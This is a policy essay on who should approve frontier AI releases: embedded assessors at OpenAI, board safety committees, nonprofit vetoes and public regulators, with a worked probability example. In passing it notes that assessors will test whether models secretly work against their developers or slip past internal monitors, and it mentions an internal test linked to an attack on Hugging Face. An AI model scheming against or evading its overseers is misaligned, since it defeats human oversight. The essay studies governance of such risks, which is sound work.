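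Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they will presumably have to apply, which the companies write themselves. Hiring the auditors first could help if it lets them criticise a draft. But as Stan points out, they have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in February and receive the first report in the summer without breaking any commitment.

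### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside organisations tested frontier models long before the accord, on terms the developers largely controlled. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account, though this does not mean that OpenAI rewrote the findings. After reviewing OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight model gpt-oss, METR (2025) said the company had asked for one material cut, a reference to an unpublished draft, and that the conclusions had not changed. OpenAI also published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had followed, and why. That is good practice, but readers have to trust that OpenAI would have treated an unfavourable report the same way.

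After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

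METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Apollo Research, with six people for four months, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks studying OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked more like contract work, but considered all four groups credible.

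Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have access to several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees can use, along with the models' raw written reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must also approve each staff member. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power and equipment. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so that readers can judge how far the limits affected its conclusions.

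A dispute over access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. Transluce can also go straight to the SSC, which gives the committee technical information not written by managers, something it has badly needed. But the committee is still OpenAI's, and even an assessor who wins every dispute only gains access to more evidence, without any authority over a launch.

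Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request the removal of confidential information. The published report cannot include results about internal-only models, which is an important restriction because an internal test led to the attack on Hugging Face. The SSC will receive the full version. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

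Critics focused on the assessors' conversations with employees. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a fuller assessment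 in early 2027.

The critics are right about the pledge, but the pilot is still an improvement on testing a finished model from outside. An assessor who can read training records might find that a safeguard has never worked, which a summary for directors would be unlikely to reveal. However, the published terms include no power to delay a release and no promise that OpenAI will wait for a report. If Transluce found a serious fault, it could tell the SSC, but unless the committee acted, OpenAI could launch anyway. Even a formal review body has little effect if a company can bypass it, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model.

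### Arguments about moving the final decision outside

The first reason to let an outside body decide is that a government answers to the likely victims of a dangerous model in a way that managers and directors do not. An outside authority can also apply one rule to every company. If OpenAI's committee held back a model for two months while Google and Anthropic released similar ones, OpenAI would lose customers and the public would gain little protection, but a regulator could hold back all three. And at a company like SpaceX, where the directors cannot dismiss the founder, only an outside body can reliably block a release he wants.

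*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order set up much of what a workable system would need, and that its main failing was to leave the system voluntary. That argument looks stronger in light of later events, because the government used compulsion within ten days anyway, and under a mandatory procedure Anthropic could at least have known the rules before it launched Fable 5.

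**Lack of expertise** is the most practical objection. The people who understand a frontier model best work for its developer, and governments struggle to match their salaries. The United States has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The James Madison Institute, which opposes compulsory approval, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024. Yet Trump gave CAISI no role in the June order, and the Commerce Department would not explain why, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The same newsletter quotes an argument for stronger public testing that even sceptics of AI risk could accept, which is that companies have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful, so the government needs some way to check their claims.

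OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack showed that better knowledge has not always led companies to better decisions. A regulator would need enough expertise to question a developer's evidence, but not enough to build the model, just as the FDA reviews drugs without inventing them.

Political pressure is a more serious problem. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in 2026, the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate, but warns that a president with this power could favour a company in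 which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users. None of this shows that officials invented the security concerns, but outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the government published neither a standard nor its reasoning.

These dangers come mostly from secret and unlimited discretion, which a law could reduce. The think tank proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include the protections American law gives to speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Such safeguards would make political abuse slower and easier to expose, but they could not prevent a government from appointing a compliant regulator.

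**Capture**, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is the opposite risk from hostile politics, but the two can occur together. The risk is greatest for the assessors, since a developer that dislikes their report need not invite them back. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before naming it as an assessor, but Goodfire declined. A public agency with its own budget and a legal right of access would have less to fear from displeasing a developer. It would still hire from the same few companies and lose staff to them, and the aducanumab case suggests that working closely with an applicant for a long time can weaken a reviewer's judgement even when nobody changes jobs.

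Delaying a release harms others besides shareholders. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell their own abroad. A regulator in Washington can do little about a model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download. But the pauses in June and July lasted less than three weeks each, and neither is likely to have changed the outcome of an international race, though a year's wait for every new model might. The length of the review therefore matters more than whether one exists, and a legal deadline would let companies plan. It is harder to decide what should happen when the deadline passes. If the model may then be released, an understaffed agency has only a veto, as the FDA had in Kelsey's time. If it may not, the agency's shortage of staff will hold up developers, and companies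 will press Congress either to pay for more reviewers or to abolish the rule.

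## What a second approval adds, and where it should sit

A regulator, a committee of directors or a nonprofit with a veto would each check a model that the chief executive already wants to release. The extra check stops some models whose danger the chief executive missed, but it also holds up some safe ones. Sah and Stiglitz worked out when this trade-off is worthwhile in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986).

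They assumed that every reviewer sometimes makes mistakes, and compared two ways of organising reviewers. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two reviewers in turn accept it. In a "polyarchy", two reviewers consider it separately and it goes ahead if either accepts it. If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p² in the hierarchy and p(2 − p) in the polyarchy. The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree. One acceptance should therefore be enough if the disputed projects would do more good than harm on average, but both reviewers should have to agree if those projects would do more harm.

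### A worked example with invented numbers

If both the chief executive and a safety committee must approve a release, the arrangement is a hierarchy in this sense. The error rates below are invented, because no company is known to have measured its own.

Suppose the chief executive would pass 20 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly block 5 per cent of safe ones. The committee, which knows less about the models, would pass 30 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly block 10 per cent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the share of unsafe models that gets through both is:

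0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 per cent

The share of safe models that at least one of them blocks is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, or 14.5 per cent

Suppose also that one model in ten is unsafe.

| Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them unsafe | Chief executive alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models released | 20 | 6 |
| Safe models blocked | 45 | 130.5 |

For each model reviewed, the committee on average prevents 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.06) = 0.014 unsafe releases and blocks an extra 0.9 × (0.145 − 0.05) = 0.0855 safe models. The committee is worth having if releasing an unsafe model does more than 0.0855/0.014 ≈ 6.1 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

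That condition is easy to meet when the possible harm is large. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents that could cause $1 billion of damage. If an unsafe release cost that much on average, the committee would be worthwhile as long as a wrongly blocked model cost less than about $160 million. At $200 billion, which is nearer to what the company calls severe harm, the limit would be about $33 billion, and few delays could cost that much. But if only one model in a hundred were unsafe, an unsafe release would have to cost 67 times as much as a wrongly blocked model for the committee to be worthwhile. A second approval therefore makes more sense for a new model with dangerous capabilities than for a routine update.

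This result depends mostly on the assumption that the committee's errors are independent of the chief executive's. If the committee misses everything the chief executive misses, 20 per cent of unsafe models still get through, and the company has gained nothing but extra delays. If the committee catches only one in five of the chief executive's mistakes, 16 per cent get through, and the break-even ratio rises from six to about 21. With a worse committee, which passed half of all unsafe models but made its mistakes independently of the chief executive, only 10 per cent would get through both approvals. Directors who read only management's summary are likely to repeat management's mistakes, so a few technical staff of their own might help them more than another distinguished member.

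A committee must also decide how many of its members have to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treated this as the same kind of trade-off between rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones, and included the cost of the reviews. Requiring all five directors to agree would stop more dangerous models than requiring three of them to, but one mistaken director could then hold up a safe model.

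### How reviewers and companies adapt

The example treats the error rates as fixed, but people behave differently when they know someone will check their work. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy set a lower standard than those in a polyarchy. A lower standard can be sensible because the hierarchy then rejects fewer good projects, but it is dangerous if the chief executive relies on a committee that is weaker than it looks. In the example, a chief executive who relaxed enough to pass 40 per cent of unsafe models would double the share that got through both reviews, from 6 to 12 per cent. At 67 per cent, the committee would add no benefit. Requiring the chief executive to sign a separate finding before the committee meets would discourage this reliance.

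Pressure on the committee could do more damage. Its members are most likely to give way over the model the chief executive most wants to release, so they would make mistakes on the same models as the chief executive. An average error rate would not show this, because the committee could be strict about minor products and still approve every flagship model.

Staged release works in the company's favour. A committee's refusal usually means a delay while the company improves a safeguard or offers the model to fewer customers, so a wrong refusal does less harm than in the example, which assumes that a blocked model is lost. Approving limited access by mistake also does less harm than approving public access by mistake. If the committee decides on public access after a month of limited use, it can look at what customers did with the model, which is evidence the chief executive did not have at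 the start.

Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring both reviewers to approve a project has the same result as letting either one veto it, provided that communication costs nothing. But a reviewer with a veto has to tell the others about an objection before they act.

### Rival developers

One company's refusal may not keep a dangerous capability from the public. Sah and Stiglitz point out that in a market, one firm can take up a project that another has rejected, whether the project is good or bad. Several AI developers together therefore resemble a polyarchy, even if each has a strict hierarchy inside.

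Suppose five developers each have a similarly dangerous model ready, the invented error rates from before apply, and errors are independent. If all five leave the decision to the chief executive, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. That chance falls only to 61 per cent if one company adds the committee, but to 27 per cent if all five do.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that one or two companies whose directors or trustees can put a social mission ahead of profit would do society little good by holding back. They expect companies without such people to rush to take the opportunities that the restrained companies give up.

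This argument is strong when the danger comes from a capability that several companies are about to have, but weaker when it comes from one company's product. If OpenAI held back a model because its safeguards were faulty, Google's release of a well-protected model would not recreate the fault. A delay by the leading company can also help because its rivals may need months to catch up, and hospitals and software companies can use those months to repair their systems.

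Competition can also weaken the standard reviewers apply. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticised a clause in version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, that let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without adequate ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. Each clause is understandable by itself, but if every developer had one, the least careful company could loosen the rules for all of them. A second reviewer inside the company would then apply the looser rule. Requiring the committee's consent to invoke the clause would at least stop the chief executive from using a rival's conduct as an excuse.

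### Management decides and others oversee

The mildest proposals, including OpenAI's plan for federal law, leave the release decision with management. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published on 2 June 2026, says that how society manages frontier risks should be decided by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". But OpenAI would leave decisions about individual releases to companies. According to a news report on longform.social, it proposes expanding CAISI, the government's testing body, without letting it become a gatekeeper. OpenAI's reason is that a shortage of government staff should not delay a model.

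The two positions are compatible if government writes binding rules and companies apply them. The concern about delays is reasonable, though you would expect a company that wants to release models quickly to raise it. In the worked example, an evaluator that cannot refuse a release would reduce unsafe releases only if its findings changed the chief executive's mind.

Fan and Nguyen would strengthen the board instead. They want state law to require a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, so Elon Musk could not have filled it alone at the early xAI. They model the committee on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They accept that it would cost start-ups money, but think the danger justifies the expense. They argue that existing structures do not work, citing the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 because they believed it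 had failed to address their concerns.

The committee Fan and Nguyen propose would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits. They do not describe a right to refuse a release, so the committee would improve the first decision without adding a second one. Finding members could also be hard, since few people have the expertise and many of them work for developers or hope to. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association might publish a list of candidates. This would be convenient but would give investors' representatives some influence over who supervises the companies those investors fund.

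### Approval above a set capability level

Other proposals would require a group of experts to agree before work on a powerful system continues. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Carter, 2026) proposes that Delaware create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, with a management board and a separate technical oversight board. The structure is borrowed from Germany, where a supervisory board sits above the managers. The law would require AI systems to pass "development gates." Carter argues that voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's trust cannot withstand the pressure of these companies' need for capital. A statute would help with that, but a law in Delaware alone would give developers a reason to incorporate in Texas or Nevada.

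*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further, but for a case where one central project builds the most advanced AI. It proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject important decisions, especially those to train a new model or give a system wider permissions. The project would have to present a safety case at set checkpoints, and technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause. These approvals come before release, so they would cover tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike competing companies, a central project would also have no domestic rival ready to release what its board refused.

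A capability threshold reserves the committee's time for the models where, on the earlier arithmetic, a second approval is most likely to be useful. But somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed it. Under OpenAI's framework, that is the Safety Advisory Group, which the chief executive appoints. If the same people decided when a model needed the committee's approval, they could avoid the committee by finding that the model fell just short of the threshold. The committee should therefore make that finding itself, or the trigger should be something harder to dispute, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

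### A veto held by a nonprofit or trust

The fund Variant argues for giving a veto to a body outside management that does not profit when the company does. A company that only has to consult such a body can listen and then go ahead anyway, so Variant argues that only a right to block a release protects the mission when doing so becomes expensive. It admits that investors dislike such controls and suggests adopting them in stages. A founder could write a basic protection into the charter at the start, then have stronger ones take effect when the company reaches a certain capability or lists its shares.

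Variant cites research finding that companies controlled by foundations, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, are about as profitable as comparable companies, take less risk and survive longer. But Fried and Reiter note that the missions of Novo Nordisk's foundation and the trust that controls Hershey fit well with investors' interests, which weakens the comparison. An AI company's nonprofit might have to reject a profitable model, and the record of those foundations provides little evidence of how it would handle that decision.

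Fried and Reiter worry more about what happens when a mission's guardians do act. They cite Ben & Jerry's, where in July 2021 the independent directors announced, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They put OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman in the same category, because it endangered investors and because some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

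Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Two cases are also limited evidence, and neither was about refusing to release a particular product. The Ben & Jerry's directors took a position on an international conflict, and OpenAI's directors tried to remove a popular chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since delayed models without any comparable crisis. Still, the two cases are a good reason to give a veto-holder a short list of decisions it can block instead of a general power to defend humanity.

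Fried and Reiter think Anthropic reduced the danger by letting a large majority of stockholders abolish its trust, but they acknowledge that trustees who can be dismissed are more likely to do too little. Since the stock market listing, the power to abolish the trust appears to belong to the founders and employees.

### Approval by a public body

A public body could bind every domestic developer, but proposals differ on how much it should decide. A commentary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts OpenAI's evaluator, which cannot block a deployment, with another framework that lets the government block or reverse deployments that fail.

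*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI (2026), starts with developers' own safety frameworks. The federal government would set minimum standards for them, independent assessors would check compliance, and officials would be able to see what developers were doing. Because no real market for private assessment exists yet, the blueprint proposes that the government do the checking at first. Approved private firms could take over gradually, but the government would always keep the authority to act if they failed. Private assessors would help with the government's shortage of expertise, and a company that had found a friendly assessor would still risk government intervention.

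The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would assign testing to institutions with a record of serving the public. It suggests pairing RAND, which can handle classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Under a single agreement, developers would commit several years of funding and give access to their models, including unreleased ones. With funding and access guaranteed, testers could publish an unwelcome result without losing either, so their errors would probably be more independent of the company's. The government would still need the power to refuse a release.

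### The four arrangements compared

The ratings in this table assume competent people and no special protections beyond those named.

| Arrangement | Information | Independence | Speed | Resistance to a controlling founder | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive decides, board oversees | Best for the executive; filtered for directors | Low | Hours or days | None | Shareholders, usually after harm; a regulator, if the company breaks its published framework |
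| Safety committee approves above a capability level | Good with its own staff, poor without | Moderate | Days or weeks | Low, unless the charter protects the committee and its members | Shareholders; state attorneys general in OpenAI's case |
| Nonprofit or trust holds a veto | Poor, unless a contract guarantees access | High if it has its own money and members | Days or weeks, but silence allows the release | High if the founder cannot change its rights or replace its members | The nonprofit or trust, in court; attorneys general if it is a charity |
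| Public body approves | Good if the law gives access and it can hire experts | High from the company, lower from politicians | Weeks or months, unless the law sets a deadline | Highest | The government, with companies able to appeal to a court |

Some of these weaknesses are easier to repair than others. A committee could hire two engineers within a few months, and a contract can give a nonprofit access to test results, but more information does not protect directors from a founder who can replace them.

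### Doubts about corporate structure

Some scholars doubt that any arrangement inside a company can withstand the financial pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but not from employees or the technology companies that supply their computers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both groups valuable shares. These groups want profit as much as ordinary shareholders do, and a company cannot operate without them.

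The chapter considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and avoids accidents. An outside body would have to measure the results, because a board that had come to favour profit could manipulate them. Such shares normally depend on about three years' performance, and some dangers may take longer to appear. The scheme could still make staff more patient with a committee that delays a launch, because they would receive fewer shares after an accident.

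In *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur conclude more harshly that nonprofit control of a profit-making company is largely symbolic. Their main evidence is Altman's return in 2023. They think governments should either make the nonprofit's powers binding, with independent governance and public supervision, or accept that these are ordinary businesses and regulate them. They wrote in January, before the SSC's two formal requests for delay became public, and "symbolic" now looks too strong for that committee.

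Andrew Goldblatt, in a paper summarised by LexBlog, compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the Defense Department in February 2026. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure, but Anthropic visibly resisted. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader, and also argues that steady commercial pressure may never trigger a formal check. This was one dispute with a government, not a release decision, so it cannot show that structure never matters. But it is a reason not to judge a company by its organisation chart. Goldblatt thinks structure can make failure visible and give it consequences. A safety committee's recorded refusal would do this if the chief executive then released the model anyway.

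A second approver also needs a standard to apply. Gadinis (2026) argues that the corporate form gives people authority over AI safety but no guidance on how to use it. In the worked example, every model is either safe or unsafe, and the reviewers only have to find out which. A real committee may agree with the chief executive about every test result and still disagree about how much risk the public should bear. This is the best reason for public officials to set at least the minimum standard, because neither an executive nor a director has any special claim to decide that for everyone else. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly concludes that citizens who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.
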